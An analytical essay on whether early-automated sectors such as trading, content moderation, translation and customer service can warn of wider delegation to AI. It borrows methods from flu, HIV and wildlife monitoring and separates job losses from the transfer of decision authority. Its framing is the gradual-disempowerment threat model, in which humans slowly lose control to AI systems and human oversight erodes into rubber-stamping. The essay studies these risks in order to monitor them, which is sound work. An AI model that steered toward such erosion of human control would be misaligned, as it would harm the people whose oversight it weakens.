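# Early-automated sectors as warning signs of wider delegation to AI

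## Why watch the sectors that automate first

Some fields gave decisions to machines long before the rest of the economy did. Computers were placing stock orders and filtering social media posts while most offices still used software mainly to store and send information. Anyone who wants early notice of how far automation will go could watch those fields, much as doctors and ecologists watch a few clinics or species for the first signs of a wider change. These clinics and species are called sentinels, small groups that observers pick in advance and watch because they should show a change before the whole population does. A sentinel sector is an industry or activity watched in the same way for signs of wider automation.

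Even if machines already decide most cases in a few fields, someone monitoring those fields may be able to conclude very little about the others. Trading and translation may have automated early because of features that nursing lacks, in which case watching traders would not help anyone foresee what happens to nurses. But if the same pressures act everywhere and only acted sooner in some fields, those fields offer the nearest thing to an advance view of the later ones.

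AI could reduce both the number of paid jobs and human control over what happens. Governments already collect statistics on jobs, though imperfect ones. The main reason to watch the sectors that automate first is the possible loss of control, which some argue could happen slowly, without any AI system seizing it.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states mostly deliver what people want, but nothing in their nature guarantees it. People keep these systems serving human interests partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. This unintended influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

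The economy is the simplest case. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and pay for labour has made up around 60% of output for more than a century. Most production is therefore by people and for people. A town has coffee for sale because its residents earn money they can spend on it. If machines did the work, that money would by default stop going mainly to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want.

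States depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, countries that live off income such as oil revenue and so need their citizens less, as a sign of what happens when that dependence weakens. Culture depends on people because ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, and a belief that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. Machines that write, select and spread ideas among themselves would remove that limit.

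Competition drives the process. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that does not, and a state that keeps people in its bureaucracy or army may fall behind a rival. Automation in one system can also reduce people's influence over the others. Companies can spend their profits from automation on lobbying. A government that taxes AI profits to support its citizens replaces their lost income, but leaves them dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than before, but lose their say over the direction of the economy and the state. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to secure basic needs.

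This argument rests on mechanisms and historical analogies, and the analogies do not all support the same conclusion. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post by a co-author of the paper of the same name, Raymond D (2025) lists Norway, an oil producer that did not become a rentier state, as a case worth studying. The post also collects readers' objections, including that people could use well-behaved AI to solve the problem and that total wealth could grow faster than the human share of it shrinks. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the resistance and open conflict that new technologies have provoked before.

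If the argument is even partly right, it is worth looking for early signs, because a slow loss of control would leave much more time to act on a warning than a sudden takeover would. That time is useful only if somebody notices the loss, and people might not. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes people losing control through a series of small decisions, each of which saves time or money. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux warns that people may lose their agency without any dramatic moment, and that the loss might feel like a convenience. Familiar indicators may not help either, because output and incomes can keep rising during relative disempowerment.

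Delay also makes the loss harder to undo. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) analyse decisions in terms of decisive coalitions, groups whose members can settle a matter if they agree, and track how many humans and AIs these coalitions contain. In the model's end state, one minimal coalition, which would no longer be decisive if it lost any member, decides everything. Well before that, people may have lost the skills and institutions they would need to take decisions back, and removing machines from every procedure that relies on them would be expensive. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar point about armed forces, where small reductions in human control may go unnoticed until people have already given up their authority. A warning is therefore far more useful while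 people still know how to do the work.

### Four terms and four sectors

Delegation means letting a machine, rule-based or learned, make a decision that a person used to make. A taxi driver who follows whatever route the satellite navigation picks has delegated the choice of route. Displacement is a fall in paid human work caused by machines doing it, as when a supermarket installs self-checkout tills and hires fewer cashiers. Either can happen without the other. The taxi driver still has a job, and the tills took over scanning and payment, which involve hardly any decisions. Displacement in one place does not determine total employment, which depends, as *AI and the Economy* (2026) explains, on how many jobs new firms and occupations create compared with how many existing firms cut.

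Decision authority is the power to set the rules, decide single cases, and stop the machine or reverse its decisions. It can be divided, as with an office spam filter: the filter decides whether each message is junk, the IT department sets its rules and can switch it off, and any employee can move a message out of the junk folder. Diffusion is the spread of a technology across firms, sectors and countries over time. For example, large chain stores took contactless cards before most market stalls did.

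Delegation is not in itself a loss of control. Under the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence and any realistic means of getting it back, so dependence or a temporary handover does not qualify. People can also keep formal authority after losing real influence. However, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, counts the delegation of key decisions to AI as part of the loss of human agency.

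Four sectors are the main ones to watch. In stock trading, computer programs choose the timing, price or size of orders. In content moderation, social media companies use software to find posts that break their rules and remove them or limit their reach. In translation, many professionals now correct a machine's draft (post-editing) instead of translating from scratch. In customer service, phone menus and chatbots handle requests that used to go to a human agent, and *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) lists customer support among the settings where AI is already displacing workers.

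Older trading and moderation systems were mostly not AI in today's sense. Trading programs typically followed fixed instructions, such as selling a large block of shares in small slices through the day, and moderation filters typically compared posts with a list of banned words or known images. The people who wrote these rules had in effect decided the cases in advance, whereas someone who trains a model on examples may be unable to predict what it will do with the next case. The long record of these two sectors is therefore evidence about delegation to machines in general, and a monitor needs a further step to apply it to learned systems.

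Trading and moderation also appear in the disempowerment argument itself. Kulveit and colleagues count trading, along with product recommendation and logistics, among the small share of economic choices that people have already delegated. They list content moderation among the ways people deliberately guide culture, so when a company automates moderation, a machine starts to operate one of the controls that their argument depends on people holding.

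### The inference and its premises

Researchers already reason from early adopters to everyone else. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) projects how many jobs AI agents, systems that carry out whole workflows, could displace in five US technology regions between 2025 and 2030, and it treats those regions as the frontier from which the effects will spread to the rest of the country. A watch on sectors makes the same move with industries in place of cities. It depends on four premises:

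1. Firms in the early sectors automated for causes that will also act elsewhere.
2. They did so earlier than other firms, by a margin long enough to use.
3. Observers can measure the change in those sectors.
4. The measure tracks human control, and not only jobs.

The sectors that automate first can warn of wider delegation to AI only if the same causes operate elsewhere. *AI and the Economy* lists what leads a firm to replace labour with AI: its cost relative to wages, the quality of its output, regulation, customers' preferences and how routine the task is. The early sectors would be a poor guide if they automated first because of an unusual mix of these, such as work that was already digital and mistakes that did little harm. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a stress test of rapid AI adoption, deliberately weights its examples towards industries with digitizable output,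 and acknowledges that in much of the economy the effect on labour may be neutral or positive. For example, AI-assisted diagnosis could raise demand for the doctors who interpret the results.

Resistance could also make the early sectors a poor guide to the later ones. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds in different places and people to mobilise against it, so the later sectors might see what happened to the early ones and refuse to follow. He cites bank runs, in which customers who expect a bank to fail cause the failure by withdrawing their money. Published warnings about automation could similarly slow its spread by rallying opponents, or speed it up by persuading managers that everyone else is about to automate.

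Early-automated sectors would give no useful warning if the later ones followed almost at once. That is a real possibility with general-purpose AI, since one language model can translate, answer customers and write code, and an improved version may affect all three kinds of work at once. The warning would also fail if the gap between sectors varied so much that nobody could predict whether it would be five years or fifty. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* remarks that economists' predictions of job losses from automation have repeatedly been right about the direction and wrong about the timing. How much warning is enough depends on who needs it, because a legislature may take years to pass a law, while a central bank can change interest rates at its next meeting.

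Measurement fails if companies keep the relevant figures to themselves or if the change takes a form that nobody records. *The Iceberg Index* (2025) estimates that current AI systems could technically perform about 16% of the labour tasks in the US classification, a potential that workforce planners mostly cannot see in their data. This estimate covers what the systems could do, rather than what firms use them for. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* describes an "observation gap", a period when displacement is well under way but does not yet show in standard labour indicators. If that gap is as wide in the sentinel sectors as elsewhere, watching them gives no earlier warning. Loss of human control is even harder to measure because, as Moon and Boudreaux note, no widely accepted metrics exist for the erosion of human decision-making. They propose three, based on the number, size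 and membership of decisive coalitions, but applying these inside a company requires first finding out who really decides there.

The last premise would be false if the available numbers measured only how much people use machines. A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, gives the example of programmers who let AI write all their code but may be as much in charge as before. Human sign-off, on the other hand, can make people seem more in control than they are. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), reviewers who receive too many requests for approval may start to approve by habit, and a firm may keep a person in the process mainly to take the blame. Moon and Boudreaux also describe what they call agenda control, in which the machine determines which options people see. For example, a moderator who reviews only the posts that software has flagged has no say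 over the rest.

Boudreaux suggests three trends to follow: how often people override the machine, how much time they have to decide, and how wide its authority is. The override rate is hard to interpret alone, because a low rate could mean either that the machine is usually right or that nobody is checking. The forum post proposes telling the two apart by slipping reviewers cases they should reject and counting how many they catch.

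### Who would use the readings

Statistical offices are the most obvious users of a sentinel list, which would help them decide which industries to ask about AI first and what to ask. Congress has encouraged the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) to evaluate AI's effects on jobs, and a text from Senator Young's office urges BLS and the Census Bureau to look at adding AI questions to their surveys. Senator Banks complains in a 2026 release that existing statistics too often miss how the tasks within an occupation are changing. Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026) reports plummeting response rates to BLS surveys and a plan to supplement them with company data. The Federal Reserve relies on BLS figures when it sets interest rates, so early and accurate data would matter well beyond the Labor Department.

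Evidence from these sectors could also help settle a dispute over how much AI will affect employment. GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* describes some economists who expect modest effects in the near term, and AI developers and other economists who warn of large ones within one to five years. Governments would prepare quite differently for each outcome.

These official efforts are about jobs, skills and adoption, but regulators have more use for measures of human control over automated systems. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as critical infrastructure and the military. A regulator drafting such a rule would want to know how similar rules fared in sectors that automated earlier, and whether the people those rules placed in the process ever stopped a machine.

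Researchers would use these measurements to check the disempowerment argument against events and to decide what to study next. Some measurement has begun. The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators from several parts of society, and the AI developer Anthropic has found that potentially disempowering conversations with its models are becoming more common. Raymond D wants a representative set of indicators that governments can understand and act on, but notes that governments may themselves have reasons to reduce human influence.

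## How disease and wildlife monitoring choose what to watch

No health service can count every case of influenza, because many people with flu never see a doctor and doctors cannot tell flu from other infections by symptoms alone. Health authorities therefore routinely collect data from a limited number of clinics and hospitals, a method called sentinel surveillance. The World Health Organization's *Global Epidemiological Surveillance Standards for Influenza* (2013) recommends this method on the grounds that a network covering every clinic costs far more, is hard to keep accurate and generally yields no more information about a common disease than a few well-chosen sites.

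### How a flu network works

A health authority starts by setting a case definition, the signs that make a patient count as a case. WHO defines an influenza-like illness as an acute respiratory infection with a cough and a measured fever of at least 38°C that began within the last ten days. Other viruses cause the same symptoms, and some people with flu have no fever, so any such definition includes some people without flu and misses some who have it. WHO's *Global Influenza Programme* accepts these errors because it uses the definition to describe trends, and for that purpose applying the same rule every week matters more than classifying every patient correctly.

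Clinic staff then apply the definition to every patient and report the number of cases and total visits each week. Without the total, a rise in cases might only mean that the clinic was busier. A laboratory tests some of the patients to find out how much of the illness is flu. WHO warns against letting doctors choose whom to test, since they tend to pick small children, the elderly and people who were already ill. It prefers a fixed rule, such as testing every tenth patient who fits the definition.

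In the US flu surveillance network, about 4,000 outpatient providers report each week to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), according to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*. To decide whether a week is unusual, CDC averages the share of visits for influenza-like illness over the weeks of the last three seasons when little flu was circulating, then adds two standard deviations. For the 2025–26 season, this gives a national baseline of 3.1% of visits. Regional baselines run from 2.0% in the region that includes Iowa to 4.5% in the region that includes New York, so a reading of 3% would be a warning in Iowa and ordinary in New York. Each sector would likewise need its own baseline, because a share of machine decisions that is normal in stock trading could be unusual in a hospital.

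When a case definition changes, data from before and after can't be compared directly. Until 2021, CDC's definition of influenza-like illness excluded patients whose illness had a known cause other than flu. CDC then dropped that exclusion, so its network now picks up illness from any respiratory virus that causes fever with a cough or sore throat. The current baseline uses only seasons since the change.

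A monitoring network also has to exist before it is needed. When a new flu strain spread around the world in 2009, most countries had no record of severe respiratory illness from earlier years, so they could not judge how bad the pandemic was. WHO adds that attempts to set up new systems during a pandemic have rarely succeeded without great effort.

Even a good sentinel network is the wrong tool for spotting a new virus in its first few patients. WHO describes a separate system for this, in which health workers immediately report any event on a known list, such as a cluster of severe pneumonia in one family or workplace, and somebody investigates each report. Someone monitoring automation would also need both kinds of system. Regular readings can track a gradual rise in machine decisions, but a yearly average might hide a single event, such as a company dismissing its last human reviewers.

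### Where to put the sites

Clinics usually join flu networks by volunteering, and volunteers may cluster in the wrong places. Polgreen, Chen and colleagues (2009), in *Optimizing Influenza Sentinel Surveillance at the State Level*, looked for better locations in Iowa with a maximal coverage model, which assumes that each clinic covers everyone within a set distance. A computer then picks sites one at a time, always adding the one that raises population coverage most, according to *Evaluating the performance of two alternative geographic surveillance schemes*. With 22 sites, Polgreen and colleagues covered more than 75% of the state's population, nearly 600,000 more people than the existing network.

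Population coverage is only one possible aim. In *Optimizing Provider Recruitment for Influenza Surveillance Networks*, researchers redesigned the Texas network by adding whichever provider contributed the most new information. Flu rises and falls at about the same time in the big Texan cities, so a few urban clinics were enough, and the method placed many more in rural areas. The researchers caution that a network tuned to seasonal flu may be poor at detecting a new pandemic strain, which may not follow the same pattern. By the same reasoning that limited the number of urban clinics, watching two sectors that always automate together would add little to watching one.

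Tracking the timing of an outbreak takes fewer sites than counting cases. *How many suffice?* shows that a much smaller network than Iowa's, which had 19 volunteer sites in 2007, would still be enough to identify the start, peak and end of an outbreak. Keeping the same sites from year to year also helps. In *Deploying digital health data to optimize influenza surveillance*, Lee, Arab, Goldlust and colleagues (2018) simulated flu networks with fixed locations and networks that recruited new locations every season, and report that the fixed design gave robust results.

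Companies that publish figures on their own automation are volunteers too, and may publish because the figures impress investors. A monitor who relied on these figures would learn mostly about firms that are proud of automating. The solution in both cases is to decide the purpose first, choose sites that fit it, and avoid replacing them with whichever company or sector is in the news.

### The canary and the well-connected friend

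Coal miners used to carry caged canaries underground to detect carbon monoxide, which people cannot see or smell. The canary was close to an ideal sentinel. It breathed the same air as the miners, and the gas harmed both by stopping the blood from carrying oxygen. The bird reacted sooner because a canary breathes more air for its weight than a person does. Miners who saw it sway or fall knew they were in danger and had to get out.

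Canaries could warn miners because both breathed the same air. The equivalent for early-automated sectors is a pressure to automate that they share with other sectors. Cheaper software might be one such pressure. Some kinds of trading favour machines because they require reactions within a fraction of a second, but most workplaces have no such need. Miners could take the link between the canary's condition and their own danger for granted, but even where sectors share a pressure, nobody has yet established how much change in a sentinel sector corresponds to how much change elsewhere.

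When a cause also spreads from person to person, observers can gain time by watching people it will reach early. People with many contacts tend to catch an infection sooner than others, but mapping everyone's contacts to find them is usually impractical. In *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, Christakis and Fowler (2010) instead picked people at random, asked them to name friends, and watched the friends.

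This works because the friends of randomly chosen people have, on average, more friends than those people do. Someone with many friends appears on more people's lists of friends. If the average number of friends in a population is μ and the variance is σ², the average friend has μ + σ²/μ friends. For example, if half of a group have two friends each and the other half have ten, the average is six and the variance is sixteen, so the average friend has about 8.7 friends.

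Christakis and Fowler tested the idea at Harvard College in the autumn of 2009. They drew 319 students at random from the 6,650 undergraduates and added 425 students whom someone in the random group had named as a friend. From September to December they followed flu diagnoses at the university health service, and from late October they also emailed the students twice a week to ask about symptoms. Based on diagnoses by medical staff, the epidemic ran 13.9 days earlier among the friends than in the random group (95% confidence interval 9.9 to 16.6 days). Based on the students' own reports, the lead time, or how much earlier a change appears in the sentinel group than in the wider population, was only 3.2 days. The lead time therefore differed about fourfold depending on how the researchers defined a case.

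Using only the data available on each day, the researchers could detect a significant lead on day 16, 46 days before the estimated peak in diagnoses. That left 46 days to prepare for the peak, although the friends were only about two weeks ahead. Students' ratings of their own popularity gave no significant lead, so asking students to name others was more useful than asking them to describe themselves. A monitor of automation could likewise ask firms whose methods they copy instead of asking each firm whether it is a pioneer.

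One outbreak on one campus is weak evidence of how long the warning would be elsewhere, and Christakis and Fowler expect it to vary with the disease, the population and the shape of the network. They also suggest using the method for behaviours that spread between people. The random group's curve then shows the general trend, and the gap between the two groups' curves shows how much the behaviour spreads through contact. If firms automate because they imitate their competitors, well-connected firms should move first. If thousands of firms adopt the same AI product in the month its developer releases it, the gap would be close to zero and the method would give almost no warning.

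### What household surveys did to the HIV estimates

HIV monitoring shows the risk of using sentinels to estimate a level when they are suited only to tracking a trend. In countries with widespread epidemics, health authorities relied on antenatal clinics, where staff already took blood from pregnant women at check-ups. Testing some of that blood for HIV gave a cheap yearly figure, which statisticians used to estimate how many people in the whole country carried the virus.

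In 2006 the United Nations programme on HIV/AIDS (UNAIDS) and WHO estimated that 39.5 million people worldwide were living with HIV. A year later they put the number at 33.2 million. *Improved data, methods and tools for the 2007 HIV and AIDS estimates* (Ghys, Walker and colleagues, 2008) gives the reasons. Researchers had compared the clinic figures with national surveys that tested people in a sample of households. Across 26 countries, the share of adults with HIV in the surveys was about 0.8 times the share in the clinics. UNAIDS and WHO therefore multiplied the clinic figures by about 0.8 wherever a country had no better data of its own.

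India's estimate fell much further. *Patterns and Distribution of HIV among Adult Men and Women in India* gives the old estimate as 5.7 million people with HIV in 2005 and the new one as 2.5 million in 2006, and attributes most of the reduction to the country's first national household survey with HIV tests. The old estimate had a plausible range of 3.4 to 9.4 million and the new one 2.0 to 3.1 million, so the ranges do not overlap. Although the old range was wide, it did not allow enough for unrepresentative sentinels.

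A warning had come from Guntur, a district in southern India, where researchers tested a large sample of the population for HIV and compared the result with the estimate from the official sentinel-based method. According to *Is the HIV burden in India being overestimated?*, the official method's figure was two to three times too high, even after the researchers adjusted the survey for high-risk groups it had under-represented. *A population-based study of human immunodeficiency virus in south India* notes that nobody had systematically checked whether India could extrapolate directly from its sentinels to its population.

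Household surveys were behind both of the main changes to the estimated number of people with HIV worldwide, the rescaling of clinic data and the new Indian estimate, though Ghys and colleagues do not give the percentage of the reduction due to each. India's estimate fell by 3.2 million, about half the global reduction of 6.3 million, though the years do not match exactly. *Producing HIV estimates*, a later history of the methods, also links the largest shift in the estimates to the inclusion of household surveys in 2007. Studies also showed that people with HIV lived longer without treatment than statisticians had assumed, which mainly lowered the estimates of new infections and deaths. The revised assumptions raised the estimated number of people who needed treatment in poorer countries from 7.1 to 9.7 million while the estimated total with HIV fell, so a health minister who had heard only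 about the lower total might have ordered too little medicine.

The clinics had mostly measured HIV rates correctly. Ghys and colleagues cite an analysis that found similar rates in the clinics and in the surveyed households near them. The error came from the clinics' locations, because urban clinics in the network were mostly in the larger cities and rural clinics missed remote areas where few women received antenatal care. Household surveys also miss some people at high risk, such as sex workers, so India's new estimate combined the survey with sentinel data on those groups.

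Sentinels measure trends better than levels, provided that their error stays the same. A network that always reads 25% too high will still show correctly whether infections have doubled. Ghys and colleagues expected the error to change, because more testing would alter who came to the clinics. They also warned that treatment would keep people alive longer, raising the share of the population with HIV even if new infections did not increase. Measures of automation can mislead in a similar way. When spammers post more, software that deletes spam makes a larger share of a website's decisions, even though no moderator has given up a decision.

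Revising only the latest estimate of how many people had HIV would have created a false trend. The 2001 figure was estimated at 40 million at the time, but later models lowered it to 30 million. With that revision, the comparison with 2007's 33.2 million shows a rise instead of a large fall. Anyone who revises a reading for a sentinel sector will have to revise its earlier readings in the same way.

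Automation's equivalent of the household survey is a survey of firms chosen at random from the whole economy. Federal surveys could serve this purpose if they included the AI questions that Senator Young's office wants, and if those questions covered who makes decisions as well as who uses the software.

### The dispute over indicator species

Ecologists have argued for decades about whether one species can stand in for others. Foresters might count one woodpecker species, for example, to judge how all the birds in an old forest are doing. Landres, Verner and Thomas criticised this practice in *Ecological Uses of Vertebrate Indicator Species* (1988), finding that ecologists defined indicators loosely and chose them by confused criteria. They recommended using indicators only when there was no other way to assess the environment. A woodpecker species may decline because of a disease that affects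 only woodpeckers, or thrive while a beetle in the same trees dies out.

David Lindenmayer and Gene Likens later contrasted indicators with direct measurement, in which ecologists measure the things they care about and draw no conclusions about the rest. *An Empirical Assessment and Comparison of Species-Based and Habitat-Based Surrogates*, which draws on 30 years of work on forest animals, warns that weak stand-ins can lead to failed monitoring programmes and land management mistakes, and calls for ecologists to test the stand-ins they use.

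Defenders of indicator species reply that measuring everything is impossible. *Informing indicator species selection by combining species associations and environmental responses* notes that groups with many species, such as plants and invertebrates, are poorly monitored around the world. Monitoring whole communities takes too many people and too much money, but ecologists can check a few indicator species more often and with less effort.

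Both sides can accept an indicator species if its link to the other species has been tested. They disagree about how often such links exist and how well a link found in one forest holds in another, or in the same forest twenty years later. People who monitor automation face the same problem. Measuring how much decision-making in translation is delegated to AI is useful in itself because the delegation affects translators and their clients, but treating it as a warning sign for accountants requires separate evidence.

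### Choosing sentinel sectors

The table turns these lessons into six requirements that a monitor can check before adding a sector to the list.

| Requirement | What to establish about the sector | Where the need for it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | The pressure that led firms to automate also acts on the sectors of interest | Canary and miner breathe the same air |
| Earlier response | The sector changes first, by a margin long enough to act on | Friends caught flu about two weeks before the random group |
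| Stable definition | Observers count the same thing in the same way every year | CDC's new case definition interrupted its series |
| Known coverage | Observers know which firms report and which do not | Antenatal clinics missed remote areas |
| Calibration survey | A random sample of the whole economy is available to correct the level | Household surveys cut the HIV estimates |
| Comparison sites | Observers also follow firms or sectors that nobody picked for being early | The random group at Harvard |

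Few sectors will meet all six requirements, and two of the requirements conflict with WHO's criterion of representativeness, which is how closely a sentinel resembles the population it represents. WHO recommends ordinary clinics over specialist ones, whereas Christakis and Fowler looked for people unlike the average student because those people caught flu early. Early-automated sectors are also unusual, for reasons that need separate study, and picking more of them would not make them typical. To compensate, the calibration survey and the comparison sites have to show how much these sectors differ from the rest.

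Flu comes back every year, so CDC can set its baseline from three earlier seasons. WHO lines up past epidemics by their peaks, averages them, and sets an alert level that about one season in twenty should cross. Forecasters can then check how often the alarm was right and adjust it. This isn't possible for AI, because a general shift of decisions from people to AI has never happened before. Nobody knows what its early weeks or years look like, or how many similar beginnings did not lead to a general shift.

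Like wider delegation to AI, the 2009 flu pandemic was new, but countries with good records could compare it with ordinary flu seasons. For AI, the closest substitute for that baseline is the history of earlier machines, such as the cash dispensers that took over part of a bank teller's job. Each of those machines did one kind of task, and most followed fixed rules, so a threshold that fits their history could be wrong for AI. A monitor can report that machine decisions in a sector are rising faster than they used to, but has no tested threshold for announcing that the wider shift has begun.

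## Counting lost jobs and counting decisions handed over

An observer can count the people who work in a sentinel sector or ask which of its decisions people still make. The two approaches can give different results because a sector can lose jobs without handing decisions to AI, and vice versa. The table gives a simplified example of each combination.

| | People keep decision authority | Decision authority moves to machines |
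|---|---|---|
| Jobs fall | A supermarket installs self-checkout tills and hires fewer cashiers, while its managers still set prices and decide on refunds | A lender dismisses its loan officers and lets a scoring program approve or refuse applications |
| Jobs hold steady | An accounting firm buys spreadsheet software, and its accountants still judge how to treat each expense | A chemical plant keeps its control-room staff, who now watch while a computer runs the process |

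Someone who tracked only employment would see no difference between the supermarket and the lender, and no change at the plant. Job losses matter to the disempowerment argument because wages and the ability to strike are two sources of people's influence. But employment statistics are least likely to reveal cases like the plant, which may be common early in automation, when firms still want staff on hand in case the machine fails.

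### Rules, cases and reversals

A firm can hand over the three parts of decision authority one at a time. If a lender's program only applies a credit-score cut-off that the directors chose, and staff can still switch it off or overturn a refusal, the firm has handed over only the decisions on individual applications.

Suppose the lender then replaces the cut-off with a model trained on past loans. Its staff choose the training data and the goal, but they no longer write the rule. If the lender later dismisses everyone who knows how to assess an application by hand, it keeps the legal right to overturn a refusal but loses most of its practical ability to do so. Employment falls only at this last step.

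Engineers have long graded how far a machine takes over a decision. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) uses a ten-level scale based on earlier work by Sheridan. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if a person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action, at level 7 the computer acts and reports afterwards, and at level 10 it acts without regard to people. Each of four functions can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

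That separation helps a monitor notice when authority has moved without an obvious handover. A moderator who decides on each post that software has flagged seems to be in charge, because the level of automation is low for choosing an action, but it is high for gathering and analysing information.

The scale describes how one decision is made but doesn't measure how many decisions are made that way. A person who approves ten loans a day and one who approves a thousand are both at level 5. The levels also don't reliably predict how well people will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control, report that models of this general kind have been little use for predicting performance.

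*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people who supervise a machine may be unable to control it. In industrial plants and aircraft, designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Skills also fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have lost the skills needed in an emergency, when the situation is unusual and calls for more skill than normal.

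Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must take over suddenly has no time to do this. The machine can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

Her most serious objection is to supervision. A firm installs a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, then asks a person to check its decisions. The person cannot follow the computer's steps in real time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". She was writing about computers that follow rules written by engineers, and a model that learned its own rules gives the supervisor even less to check against. She argues from earlier studies and plant experience, so her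 paper doesn't show how often supervision fails. But it gives anyone monitoring delegation to AI a reason to ask whether the people with formal power to intervene have the time, information and practice to use it.

### How review thins out

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, divides work into execution, which is producing something, and evaluation, which is judging whether it is good enough. Execution includes writing code, drafting a report or entering data. Evaluation includes auditing, diagnosing and approving. This division differs from the familiar one between routine and non-routine work. A surgeon performing a difficult operation is doing non-routine execution, while a clerk comparing forms with a checklist is doing routine evaluation.

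To measure the difference, Gan had a language model score each of the 19,265 task descriptions in O\*NET, a US database of occupations, on how much of the task is execution. Four people scored a random sample of 200 tasks, and the model's scores correlated 0.81 with their average. The four people's scores differed from one another by an average of about 24 points on a 100-point scale. Many tasks therefore can't be clearly classed as execution or not.

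Cheap execution puts pressure on evaluation because more output arrives for the same people to check. Gan expresses this with a formula for the checked share, φ:

φ = min{1, m + (1 − m) × V / (κG)}

G is the volume of output, and m is the share of checking that a machine can do regardless of volume. V is the human reviewers' capacity, and κ is the capacity each piece of output uses. The ratio V/(κG) is therefore the share of the human workload that the reviewers can handle. The minimum is needed because the share checked cannot exceed 100%.

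If a fifth of the checking is mechanical and the reviewers can manage half of the rest, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If output then doubles with the same number of reviewers, they can manage only a quarter of the rest, and the share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4.

If a firm produces 100 reports a week, software might check 20, people might check 40 and nobody would check the other 40. If output doubles to 200, software checks 40, people still check 40 and 120 go unchecked. The reviewers are as busy as before and none has lost a job, but the share of reports that people check has fallen from 40% to 20%. The firm could restore the old share by doubling its reviewing staff. It could also do so by halving the time reviewers spend on each report, but each check would then be less useful.

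The result depends on output growing and on human judgement being hard to replace. Software can check that every set of accounts adds up, in which case m is 1 and the share reviewed never falls. Gan's formula also describes only capacity, so it does not predict how many errors get through.

Gan looked for this pressure at ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its submissions and reviews. Reviewed submissions rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026, but the number of reviews per paper also rose, from three to about four. This was partly because the conference began requiring every submission to have an author registered as a reviewer in 2025. The average review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, which is still longer than in 2019. Reviewers' average confidence in their judgement slipped from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale. The conference thus avoided the predicted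 fall by recruiting reviewers, and there is only slight evidence that each review became shallower. Gan does not treat the case as a causal test because several other things changed at the same time.

If firms stop hiring beginners, the supply of experienced reviewers will eventually fall, even if firms keep all their present reviewers. People often learn to judge work by doing it, and Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned to run them by hand. The decline would start only when the missing beginners would have become senior, and in Gan's illustrative scenario half of it arrives about two decades after that point. No data can test this yet, but if the effect is real, figures on the hiring of young people bear on future human control.

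### A warning that counts jobs

The best-known early warning about AI and work concerns young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from ADP, a US payroll company, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms have between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month. The paper ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or help with. Its findings were first published in August 2025 and revised a year later.

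They find no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. For every 100 young workers each group had at the start, the more exposed group had 89 at the end and the less exposed group had 110, a gap of 19%. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

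Firms opened the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. Employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. This makes AI a plausible cause, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

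Their own checks give reasons for caution. Controlling for the share of graduates in an occupation halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from about 18 to 9 percentage points. That could mean something else has hurt young graduates, or that AI affects precisely the knowledge colleges teach. The ADP payroll sample also overstates the national pattern so far. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in that sample, while in a large government survey it was 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

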